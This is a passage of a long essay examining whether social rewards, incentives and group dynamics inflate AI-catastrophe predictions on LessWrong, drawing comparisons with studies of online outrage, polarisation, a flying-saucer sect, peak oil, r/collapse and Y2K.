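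The team treated the surge as a problem, which it would not have done if it had wanted to spread alarm. It worried that people with other interests would leave, and that newcomers would learn about AI without learning to reason carefully. So it promoted older essays on rationality, gave readers filters for hiding topics, and by January 2023 had changed the default ranking to favour posts on rationality and on how the world works.

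Some readers were already close to leaving. One wrote that talk of AI triggered severe anxiety, and that hiding posts with the AI label had not kept enough of it out. Another found so many AI posts that he read almost none of them and visited less often. When readers like these leave, they stop voting, so the scores increasingly reflect the people who tolerate or enjoy the subject.

Testing whether pessimism itself earns karma would require comparing posts that differ in pessimism but share a subject and have similar authors and audiences. Two well-known posts from June 2022 look at first like such a pair. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants", gives his reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. Two weeks later Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*.

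| | *AGI Ruin* | *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* |
|---|---|---|
| Karma | 908 | 888 |
| Comments | 701 | 220 |
| Links from other posts (earlier count) | 159 | 28 |

The difference in karma is trivial. Two strong votes from members with 25,000 karma would close it.

But the two posts cannot show that readers reward alarm and reassurance equally, because Christiano's post is not reassuring. He opens by agreeing that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that dangerous ones could plausibly exist soon. Both men were also already famous on the site, and Christiano's post drew readers from the argument that Yudkowsky had started. Karma also doesn't measure how many people read each post without voting.

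The other two rows of the table show a much larger gap. Readers approved of the two posts about equally, but they wrote three times as many comments on Yudkowsky's and linked to it nearly six times as often. An author who wants to be talked about might conclude that alarm helps. But many of those links may come from people who disagreed with him, and a post that sets out a position usually attracts more links than a reply to it.

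Other posts from that year don't settle the question either. The five with the most karma were all about AI. Yet "Death with Dignity", perhaps the bleakest of the year, had 334 points when *AGI Ruin* had 870. A technical analysis by Neel Nanda of how a small neural network learns had 367, although interpretability is supposed to offer little emotional reward. "Simulators", a long theoretical essay on what language models are, had 612. Someone else could choose examples that support the opposite conclusion. A proper study would draw posts at random, have people rate their pessimism without seeing the scores, and compare the scores of each author's gloomier and more cheerful posts.

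### A distorted picture without any exaggeration

Readers can end up with an exaggerated view of what the community believes even if every author is honest. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten authors each publish a p(doom), and their estimates are normally distributed around 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten will be about 35%, the next about 30% and the third about 27%. Readers who see only those three will see an average of about 31%, although the average of all ten is about 20%.

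Suppose there are a hundred authors with the same spread of opinions, and readers again see only the three highest estimates. The average they see rises to about 42%. A community can therefore look more frightened as it grows, even if no member changes their mind.

Votes are only one possible filter on which views get heard. Someone who puts the risk at 2% has less reason to write about it than someone who puts it at 60%, and a podcast host choosing between them will probably invite the more worried one, much as editors learn to prefer negative headlines. This kind of filtering seems to have misled Valentine about how soon most forecasters expected AGI. Surveys help correct for it because quiet members can answer them too.

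### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made a harsher accusation in "The AI Timelines Scam" in July 2019. She argued that people profit from predicting that AGI will come soon, and that this makes their predictions unreliable. She had been talking with a colleague about an AI organisation that expected AGI soon for reasons it said it had to keep secret. The colleague admired this as a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

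She first argues that people who seek large amounts of funding must claim that their project is worth the money, and an AI project looks more valuable if success is near. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that scientists would simulate a human brain within ten years. His Human Brain Project won 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, and by 2013 many people considered it a failure.

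Taylor also described the fear of missing out. During the Cold War, the US Air Force warned of a "missile gap", falsely claiming that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles, which helped to justify building more American ones. (One reader objected that the source Taylor cited described bad intelligence and political opportunism, not a deliberate lie.) Taylor thought that Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of 1982 had served the same purpose for AI. It spent about $400 million and is widely remembered as a failure, but other countries could point to it as a reason to spend more. She heard a similar argument in conversations about AI risk, that if somebody careless is about to build AGI, careful people must build it first and deserve the resources to do so.

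Secrecy protects such claims from criticism. The people Taylor had talked to also thought they had to discuss strategy in private, so that rivals would not get the wrong ideas. She thought that little evidence supported these fears, and that false alarms would leave the community less able to notice a real threat.

Taylor's last argument is about how the field treats critics. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI techniques of the time could not produce general intelligence, and AI researchers shunned him. Taylor saw a milder version of this in the treatment of Gary Marcus, a psychologist who says that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, cannot reason properly on its own. Yann LeCun, one of the method's pioneers, told Marcus to "stop making a career of criticizing it without proposing practical alternatives". A DeepMind researcher complained that Marcus took his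 criticism to the press instead of to colleagues. If critics must propose alternatives, Taylor observed, they can attack one route to AI only by offering another, so the public never hears that no route is in sight.

She concluded that people were "being duped into believing a lie" and cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

Scott Alexander first objected to the words "lie" and "scam" because they suggest deliberate deceit, while most of Taylor's evidence was about biases that people might not know they had. He expected Taylor to be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was probably biased, as everyone is. Taylor replied that Bernie Madoff's clients lost their money whether or not Madoff admitted to himself what he was doing. Alexander later expanded his argument into an essay, "Against Lie Inflation".

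His second, stronger objection was that Taylor had listed pressures towards early dates without asking whether equally strong ones pushed towards late dates. One could write the same kind of essay about the Democratic Party, listing the family ties and advertisements that lead people to support it, without mentioning that the same influences lead people to support Republicans. If a writer could assemble such a list whichever side was more biased, the list is not evidence about which side is. He suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

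Taylor answered that a court does not throw out a case because a lawyer could argue the other side, and that she could not have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates without lying. The comparison partly supports her, since a prosecutor may present only one side, but a court also hears the defence, which other readers soon supplied. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had all told the public that AGI was far away. Researchers who had lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after broken promises, regarded long timelines as the respectable view and early dates as hype. One reader noted that a researcher could get most of the benefits by calling AGI remote and practical AI revolutionary, since this makes the work important without requiring anyone to worry about the end of the world. Taylor had also quoted criticism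 of Marcus by Zachary Lipton, a professor, who replied that he was more sceptical of early AGI than Marcus was. Taylor added notes to the essay conceding that some of the critics she quoted were not promoting short timelines, though she still thought their rules for criticism protected those timelines.

The readers who defended secrecy also had a reasonable case. Suppose a biologist reads that terrorists could never make a biological weapon and knows this is false. She cannot refute it without explaining how to make one. Another reader proposed a compromise for AI, that forecasters publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning they are holding back. Outsiders could then at least discount the hidden part.

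One participant warned in 2019 that non-profits and universities profit from describing a technology as both promising and dangerous, because people then pay for their advice. They expected public enthusiasm to collapse and take funding for legitimate research with it. Six years later, they said they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. The boosters had been right that people were underrating AI, whatever their motives. This reversal shows that a forecaster's motives are a poor guide to whether the forecast is right, although the executives' ten-year prediction about AGI runs until 2029 and is still open.

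The essay also provides less evidence about rationalists than its reputation on LessWrong might suggest. The funding it describes goes to neuroscientists, missile builders and the Japanese government, and the critics it cites are arguing with academics on Twitter. Only the passages on secrecy and the race to build AGI draw on discussions within the AI-risk community, and there Taylor relies on private conversations that readers cannot check.

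### Status, dates and a title

Yudkowsky says he used to yell at people in the community to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs", and that they now trade made-up values of p(doom) instead. The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, thinks people discuss timelines because it feels like a game and gives them the chance to be right. She says she has watched people give up good projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse. Another participant replied that forecasts had persuaded governments and others outside the community to pay attention, and that better forecasts would still improve important decisions.

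A p(doom), the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe, is a convenient badge because people can easily compare theirs. Announcing a p(doom) of 90% takes no effort, and no event can contradict it for years. In a group that admires foresight, people can then start competing on the number, as in Nguyen's value capture. But a number also commits people to something, since a forecast with a date can turn out to be wrong in a way that merely calling AI terrifying can't.

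The title "AI 2027" shows how these motives mix. Yudkowsky thought it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, and that more cooperative people would suffer for it. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that his team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained beforehand. Kokotajlo had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like" for a while, until discussions convinced him that the title should be short and include the year. The team then held a survey, in which he ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. In hindsight, he thought only his third choice would have been better than "AI 2027".

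Several people defended the title. A colleague said that 2027 was roughly the year the team considered most likely, and that the website had made clear it was not a confident prediction. Habryka thought that anyone who believes in such an early date should say so loudly, both to warn people and so that others can correct them when the prediction fails. Another supporter doubted that any other title would have attracted as much attention. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. Because the date Kokotajlo believed in also made the best title, it was easy to overlook how the title would read in 2028.

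Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, argued against the concern with AI catastrophe in a 2016 talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He began with the physicists of 1945, who wondered whether the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, and then set out Bostrom's argument fairly enough that some listeners might have accepted it. Half of his reply addresses the argument itself. He doubts that "intelligence" is well enough defined to support it, or that intelligence brings control. As examples, he says that Einstein could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus in 1932.

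In the other half, Cegłowski asks what kind of people believe the argument and what believing it does to them. He compares them to a cult whose members have clever answers to every question but still live in a compound and wear robes. A sensible visitor, he says, would leave without refuting anything. He thinks the idea flatters programmers by casting people like them as the saviours of the universe. He also says that enthusiasts gain credibility with one another by having more outlandish ideas, since these show the courage to follow an argument to its end. In his view, they neglect the harm that people are already doing with AI, such as surveillance.

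His claim about outlandish ideas could be tested on LessWrong, and the near-tie between Yudkowsky and Christiano is slight evidence against it, since Christiano earned almost as much credit for explaining where the more extreme view went too far. His argument about the robes is weaker, because looking strange doesn't show that a group's concern is unfounded. A visitor to Los Alamos in 1945 would have found physicists living in a guarded compound in the desert and discussing whether they might ignite the atmosphere, a question they dealt with by doing the calculation.

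### Rewards for calm, dissent and getting it right

Sounding alarmed also exposes members to ridicule. In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, internetofbugs complains that no evidence could change members' predictions, and mocks the "AI 2027" team for moving their dates. Most people do not want friends or employers to see them that way. Before 2022, fear of ridicule may even have kept the community's mood artificially calm. Yudkowsky suspects that the tone changed so quickly because others had already reached similar conclusions and were waiting for somebody else to say that everyone was going to die.

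Salaries can encourage or discourage alarm. A person whose job is to prevent an AI catastrophe would find it awkward to decide that none is coming. Yudkowsky seems to recognise the problem. In a comment collected in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he says he once received a gift of cryptocurrency from outside MIRI, partly so he would have enough savings to feel free to speak or change his mind. He adds that in 2001 he told the institute's main financial supporter that its original mission might have to change, because alignment might be a problem after all.

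For many technical people, though, acting on the alarm means a pay cut. In 2022 some readers pointed out that AI safety funders had more money than good projects to spend it on. A software engineer with three children and more than ten years' experience replied that he would still be starting over as a beginner and could not expect anyone to match his salary.

AI companies pay much better, and much of that pay is equity, which gains value if powerful AI arrives soon and loses value if governments halt development. Employees therefore have a financial reason to believe that powerful AI is coming soon and that their company can manage the danger. They can also lose money by speaking out. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He would have signed if he had cared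 only about money. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it.

Dissent can earn a great deal of credit on LessWrong, where Christiano's post received 888 points, but less established people have more to fear from it. In a comment on the post, a mathematics graduate student said he had privately written a similar list of disagreements with Yudkowsky. Asked why he had not published it, he said that it would have taken a lot of work, that he had (rightly) expected somebody better known to do it well, and that he was moving into alignment research and did not want to seem a self-important newcomer. Another commenter said that people who disagree with Yudkowsky have to meet a much higher standard than those who agree with him. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who often disagrees with Yudkowsky, said he tries to ignore the social side and ask only whether each claim is true,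 which is good advice but easier to follow for people who already have a reputation.

Failed predictions should eventually damage the reputations of people who exaggerate. Yudkowsky has a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether the world will end by 2030, and other members remember him making remarks that implied dates around 2028. Members also lose credit for predicting dates that are too late. Yudkowsky now calls people fools for having believed forecasts of 2050. One commenter replied that if dangerous AI arrives after 2037, Yudkowsky's own hints will have been further off than those forecasts.

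This penalty comes slowly and often falls on people who didn't make the predictions. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* predicts a financial crash far larger than the collapse of FTX, and suggests it could discredit both the idea of imminent AGI and the effective altruists who promoted it. A reader agreed that effective altruists were overestimating how close AGI is and would lose some credibility. He added that even a 10% chance of AGI from current methods would justify their work, which is true but may not impress a public that remembers only the missed date. "AI 2027" found its audience within weeks, but any embarrassment will come years later and extend to people who never agreed with it. One member who publicly gives long timelines, but still thinks superintelligence would be deadly, wishes someone more prominent would say both things now, so that at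 least one person would still have credibility if the early predictions fail.

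## How do other groups keep predictions of catastrophe alive?

LessWrong's public scores show which posts readers liked, but not whether the scores changed what authors wrote next or whether anyone became more frightened as a result. Psychologists and sociologists have looked for such effects in other groups, including Twitter users, readers of clickbait, a flying-saucer sect and people who expected oil to run short. Each finding applies to rationalists only if their community resembles the group studied in whatever produced the effect.

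### Likes and outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) asked whether likes and shares train people to express moral outrage. They defined outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong, plus a reaction such as blaming someone or wanting to punish them. They trained a program to recognise outrage using 26,000 labelled tweets, then ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's disputed nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines forcibly removed from an overbooked plane.

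When likes and shares on a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed about 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The analysis controlled for feedback on the user's other tweets, so the result doesn't just show that people tweet more when praised. In two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 240 participants in total, rewarding outrage also produced more of it.

The researchers point out that a small effect can add up across a network, or for a politician with a huge following. But the effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer. Users also picked up habits from the people around them. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, people depended less on likes when deciding whether to express it.

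The finding about outrage may not extend to alarm about AI, which is mostly fear. When Brady and colleagues repeated the analysis for negative tweets in general, a category that includes fear and sadness, the effect was smaller among the politically engaged users and absent among the others. For the finding to apply to LessWrong, readers would have to reward alarm more than calm, and authors would have to respond by sounding more alarmed. Because karma scores are public, a researcher could test the second condition by checking whether authors write something gloomier after a gloomy post earns more karma than they usually get. An author who posts once a month gets far less of this feedback than someone who tweets every day, though comments add to it.

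Readers can also overestimate each other's feelings. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote a message, and asked other people to judge the writer's outrage from the text. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported. If LessWrong readers make the same mistake about fear, they may overestimate how frightened their friends are. A census could test this by asking people for their own p(doom) and their guess at the median answer.

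### Clicks on bad news

Readers have to open a post before they can vote on it, and the headline can affect whether they do. The website Upworthy used to test headlines by randomly showing visitors different ones for the same story. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, covering about 54,000 headlines and 205 million views. In one experiment, 0.79% of viewers clicked on a story about cannabis when the headline promised to make both sides angry, compared with 0.58% when it called the question "kind of important".

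Across all the experiments, each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one negative word added about 32 clicks per 100,000 views. Editors chose the words, so a headline with a negative word may differ from its rivals in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for length and complexity.

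The researchers had predicted that sad, angry and fearful words would all attract clicks. Sad words did, but angry words had no clear effect and fearful words slightly reduced clicks. They suggest this is because people click in private but share in public, where they care about their reputation and showing which group they belong to. Negative articles do seem to be shared more, as *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) reports.

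This counts somewhat against the view that fear alone fills the front page of LessWrong. If members behave like Upworthy's visitors, a frightening title should put some of them off, even if those who read the post go on to discuss and share it. The many comments and links that *AGI Ruin* attracted would fit that pattern, but they are very weak evidence for it. A researcher who reads about AI for work may also respond differently from someone browsing a site that advertised itself as a source of positive news. LessWrong's developers could learn more by testing different titles for the same post.

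### Discussion among like-minded people

Talking with people who already agree can make a person's opinion more extreme. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, gave people written dilemmas, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. Each person named the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the move. They then discussed the cases in groups, and the groups generally accepted worse odds than their members' earlier average. Later researchers found dilemmas on which groups became more cautious. Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already lean, a pattern psychologists call group polarisation.

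Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in political attitudes in 1969. French secondary-school students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and their dislike of Americans also grew. "What Happened on Deliberation Day?" (2007) describes a test closer to real politics, which David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran in Colorado in 2005. They put about 60 people into small groups, each drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. The participants gave their opinions on three issues privately, discussed the issues, and gave their opinions again. After discussing whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, liberals became more favourable to it and conservatives more hostile. Members of the same group also ended up closer to each other in their opinions.

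Psychologists have two main explanations. People may compare themselves with the group and move towards the position it seems to admire, or they may be persuaded by new arguments, most of which favour the side the group already prefers. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review found evidence for both, but the effects of the arguments were larger.

The explanations matter because it can be rational to shift your view in response to new arguments. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each learns a separate fact that would justify raising this to 70%. When they compare notes, both should move to about 84%, which is more extreme than either was before, because their odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9. But if both learned the same fact from the same essay, they should stay at 70%.

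A more recent experiment shows that a one-sided group can become more accurate. For "The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds" (2019), Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which partisans tend to err in opposite directions. Participants saw estimates from other members of their party and could revise their own. Both sides became more accurate, and the gap between them shrank. Participants exchanged only numbers, so nobody could persuade the others with a vivid story or a one-sided list of reasons.

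LessWrong would be at risk of harmful polarisation if its members mostly lean towards alarm, hear few opposing arguments, and count agreement from friends who have read the same essays as independent evidence. The success of Christiano's post shows that members do hear some disagreement. Many of them learned the argument from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. Sharing p(doom) figures may do less harm than sharing essays if people write down their figures before they see anyone else's.

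A better test would be to ask newcomers for their estimates when they join and again a year later, and compare their answers with those of people who follow AI news but don't use the forum. The jump in estimates after the Harvard talk is not enough to show that a like-minded group raises them, because an advocate can persuade people without such a group.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

Many people who compare AI forecasters to a doomsday sect have in mind the group described in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that extraterrestrials had told her a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences, along with several paid observers. They reported that when no saucer came,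 the most committed believers kept their faith and began to seek converts, which they had hardly done before.

Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy finds it painful to admit that the prophecy was false. Persuading other people to believe it makes it seem more likely to be true. The psychologists expected this response only when believers were deeply committed and had friends who shared the belief, and when the prediction was specific enough for events to refute it.

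Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's newly opened papers and the flying-saucer magazines of the time. He found that the group had actively recruited for months before the predicted date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, published the prophecy in a magazine, and Martin clashed with police over her approaches to high-school students. The psychologists' own notes describe members pressing five teenage boys to accept that they were among the elect.

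The book also interprets similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, a visit the book places in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had already failed to arrive once, she spent an hour and a half with a visiting airman, and the book uses this visit to illustrate the group's new enthusiasm for recruiting.

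The observers had also influenced the group they were studying. Martin called Riecken "the favorite son of the Most God", and Riecken wrote that he could have taken over the movement if he'd had a message to offer. On the night of the failed rescue, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead replied with a speech about how much he had given up. His line "I can't afford to doubt" sounds like perfect evidence for the theory, but he said it in response to Riecken's request. Riecken went back inside and announced that his faith had returned. Martin brightened and began to write a new message, which said that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

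This explanation did not last. By 1955 Martin was telling a magazine editor that she had never really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. The group broke up. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, and Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in any of them. Martin and the Laugheads still believed in extraterrestrials and psychic messages, but they had believed in both before they met. According to the psychologists' book, the Laugheads were waiting for another saucer in May 1955, a date that came from a rival medium.

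Kelly concludes that the authors misrepresented the case deliberately. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, suspected that Kelly exaggerates the difference between the book and the archive, but admitted to having read neither. Part of Kelly's case relies on what the Laugheads didn't say. He found no record of them formally giving up the prophecy, only that they never promoted it again despite having plenty of chances. That is good evidence that they stopped recruiting for it, but weaker evidence about what they privately believed.

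Studies of other groups contradict only part of the original claim. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal group who had spent weeks in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. The members did not seek converts afterwards, and Kelly counts the study as a failed replication. But Hardyck and Braden also reported that the members kept their faith, having decided that God had been testing them. Studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that recruitment fell after failed predictions, although the movement survived. Kelly also warns that surviving sects are easier to study than those that vanished. One influential review counted five groups as survivors, but he says that two of them had broken up at once, one had lost many members, and nobody could confirm what had happened to another.

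Most of the evidence for dissonance theory comes from laboratories, so the theory does not depend on Martin's group, but the laboratory evidence has weakened too. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues repeated a standard experiment in 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 participants. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will change their minds more, but feeling free to refuse made no clear difference.

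The evidence still supports the modest claim that some people explain away a failed prediction for a while, especially when they are with others, and that a broad worldview can outlast a specific date. It no longer supports a general rule that failure makes believers more fervent. If LessWrong followed the pattern that Kelly describes, some members would drop out after an uneventful 2028, and others would keep their general view of AI and adopt somebody else's date. Keeping the general view would not alone show that they were rationalising, since a missed date is little evidence about how dangerous AGI would be. It would be stronger evidence of rationalising if members who had named a date later denied having meant it.

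### What people get from being together

The sociologist Randall Collins offers a different explanation of how groups sustain conviction. In *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004), he argues that people go from one encounter to the next in search of what he calls emotional energy, a feeling of confidence, warmth and enthusiasm. An encounter produces this energy when people are physically together, know who belongs, pay attention to the same thing, and share a mood. The shared attention and shared mood strengthen each other, as when laughter spreads through a theatre.

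A successful ritual leaves people with more energy and a stronger sense of belonging. It also gives them symbols, such as a flag, a song or a phrase, that bring back the feeling. People become angry at anyone who insults those symbols. The energy fades within days or weeks, so the group has to meet again. On this account, a prediction of catastrophe could be one of these symbols. Members would repeat it partly because it reminds them of their best evenings together, and an objection to it would feel like an attack on their friends.

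Part of Collins's theory can be measured. In 2011 Ivana Konvalinka and colleagues published heart-rate recordings from 38 people at a fire-walking ritual in a Spanish village. The heart rates of the fire-walkers and of spectators who were their friends or relatives rose and fell in similar patterns, while those of unrelated spectators did not. The study shows that people can share arousal without sharing the activity, but that their relationship matters. The researchers did not measure beliefs, and the step from shared excitement to lasting conviction is the least tested part of the theory.

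Collins thinks that physical presence matters a great deal and that contact through screens is a weaker substitute. His theory therefore explains less about LessWrong, since most of its readers have never visited the community in California, than about Berkeley group houses, workshops and the winter Solstice gathering. If the theory is right, people who often attend such events should be more committed than equally well-informed people who only read, and their commitment should weaken after they move away. A group that met to celebrate careful disagreement would produce emotional energy in the same way, so the theory explains how strongly people hold to their group's symbols but doesn't predict whether those symbols will be alarming.

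### Peak oil

Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to decline permanently. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak by about 1970, and it did. In 1998 two other geologists, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, predicted in *Scientific American* that world production of conventional oil would begin to fall within about ten years. According to Yale-NUS, people who fervently believed that the peak was imminent formed a subculture as oil prices rose in the mid-2000s. Many expected industrial society to collapse when the peak came.

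Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, a social scientist, studied these "peakists" for his book *Peak Oil* (2015). According to a review in Resilience (2017), he used surveys, interviews and field notes, and had attended the movement's international conference in Denver in 2009. More than 1,500 people volunteered to answer the surveys, so the results may overrepresent the most involved. The peakists shared their hopes and fears on websites and forums, and in videos and novels. Most leaned left, yet fear of what was coming turned many of them into survivalists. They prepared themselves and their households, and put much less effort into changing government policy. Schneider-Mayerson connects this to the spread of libertarian attitudes in American life, even among people who would not call themselves libertarians.

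The forecast then failed. Oil reached a record $147 a barrel in July 2008 and crashed within months. American companies learned to extract large amounts of oil from shale by fracturing the rock, and by 2018 the United States was producing more than at its 1970 peak. The forecasters were roughly right about conventional wells, whose production stopped growing much after the mid-2000s, but they badly underestimated the substitutes for conventional oil.

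Most members drifted away. The Oil Drum, the movement's best-known discussion site, stopped publishing new articles in 2013, and its editors blamed a shortage of contributors and the cost of running it. Another site, Energy Bulletin, had already become Resilience and broadened its focus to how communities could cope with environmental and economic shocks. Some members kept their original view and argued that shale had only delayed the decline. Few tried harder to convert outsiders, which fits Kelly's account better than Festinger's.

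One peakist objection to the book also applies to research on rationalists. Energy Skeptic's *Review of Schneider-Mayerson* complains that he never criticises peak oil scientifically, and instead uses damning language to suggest that peakists are cult members and selfish survivalists. The complaint about method is partly fair, because a survey of believers cannot show how much oil is in the ground. But Schneider-Mayerson was studying a political culture, and he could describe how people behaved without determining how much oil was left.

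Peakists gathered when oil prices rose and dispersed when supply recovered, so events outside the group strongly influenced their numbers. If LessWrong is similar, several years of stalled AI progress should shrink the audience for AI catastrophe, even if its members have become friends. The surge of AI posts in 2022, when impressive new systems appeared, is consistent with this, since a group sustained only by internal rewards should be less sensitive to such news. Rationalists, though, have responded to the danger by founding research institutes and campaigning for new policies, while many peakists learned to store food.

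### r/collapse

The Reddit forum r/collapse is for people who think civilisation may break down fairly soon, with climate change among the main reasons. It grew from under 50,000 subscribers in 2017 to over 450,000 by December 2022. Perrigo (2020), in *What Reddit's /r/Collapse Can Teach Us About Doomscrolling*, reported that the forum was making its users depressed about the state of the world.

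Huang (2023), in *Seeking out Worrying Information*, asked members why they stayed. He interviewed three moderators, seven users of the forum, and five users of its companion chat server, which had about 2,000 members. Most had come to expect a collapse before they found the community. Some traced this to a particular shock, such as working in disaster relief after a hurricane or learning about the decline of insects. They wanted to know that others felt the same way. Most of the forum users read without posting and took comfort from seeing other people express the same worries. The chat users wanted to be heard, and several had made close friends. One said he stayed because of these friendships.

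Members also valued the forum's information. Moderators approve every post before it appears, and members praised the resulting quality. Some thought they could find truths there that the mainstream news left out. Others were more detached, which shows that people can take part in a catastrophe community without much confidence in the catastrophe. One woman in her sixties gave most of what she read there about a 5% chance of happening, and thought that was enough to take it seriously. A man in his fifties used the forum to gauge public opinion and disliked the misanthropy he found there.

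Several participants had acted on their fears by gardening, learning to preserve food, planning to buy farmland or moving to places they thought safer. One campaigned for his town to let its lawns grow wild, and another wanted to reform zoning laws. They trusted local action partly because they had given up on politicians. One participant doubted that the forum's growth would help, because people in a larger crowd are more likely to assume that somebody else will act.

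Huang's fifteen interviews can show what rewards some members notice, but not how common those rewards are or whether the forum made anyone more pessimistic. All but two of the participants were men, all had volunteered, and the interviews missed people who had left because the forum made them miserable. The comparison with LessWrong is reasonable in that both communities have a large audience that mostly reads and a much smaller circle of friends, and people can stay in either for both the company and the information. If LessWrong also attracts mainly people who were already worried, its high estimates of risk would come more from who joins than from what happens after they join. But the arguments about AI are less familiar than those about climate change, so more of LessWrong's members may have first encountered them on the forum.

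### Y2K

In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits. A program that recorded 1999 as "99" would record 2000 as "00" and might treat it as 1900. It could then calculate that someone born in 1960 was −60 years old, or reject a new credit card as long expired. Much of this software was still running banks, hospitals and power companies in the 1990s. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, warned of the danger in a magazine article called "Doomsday 2000", then spent years trying to get managers to act.

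Some of the fear went far beyond the evidence. Survivalists stocked up on food, and Gary North, a Christian writer, used his website to predict the collapse of modern society. But companies and governments also checked and repaired their software. Gartner, a research company, had estimated that this would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Very little happened on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the whole affair had been a hoax.

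The Y2K errors were real, and a few survived the repairs. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for several months and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Programmers had found many more faults before 2000 by setting clocks forward on test systems and watching what broke. Their records are better evidence about the danger than the quiet New Year, which would have been quiet whether the danger was imaginary or the repairs had worked.

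Sceptics reasonably pointed out that countries that prepared late for Y2K or spent little on it, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin later argued that much of the money had been wasted and that organisations could have fixed many systems more cheaply after they failed. Defenders replied that those countries relied less on old custom-built software and benefited from repairs that foreign suppliers had already made. Both sides can be partly right, since people can overspend on a real hazard.

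De Jager also behaved differently from the people who predicted collapse. In early 1999, before the date that would test his warning, he announced that the work had gone well enough to avoid doomsday. Some of his former allies were furious. The alarm had presumably brought him attention and income, but he changed his message when the repairs progressed.

Members of the community could use Y2K to explain a decade without an AI catastrophe only if they could point to particular dangers that they or others had found and removed, in enough detail for an outsider to check. Otherwise anyone whose prediction of catastrophe failed could claim to have prevented it. Providing this evidence would be harder for them than for the programmers of the 1990s, who knew what the fault was and could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. No similar test can show in advance how a superintelligence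 will behave.

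## What do studies and members' accounts show about life in the community?

Nobody appears to have published a study that followed newcomers to the rationalist community for several years, and evidence about flying-saucer believers and oil forecasters can only suggest what might be happening there. Scholars have described the community's institutions, CFAR has surveyed people who came to its workshops, and some members have written about their own lives. News coverage gives the most detail about the worst cases, which involve very few people.

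### From student society to career

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues give the fullest academic account in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and others with related ideas have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

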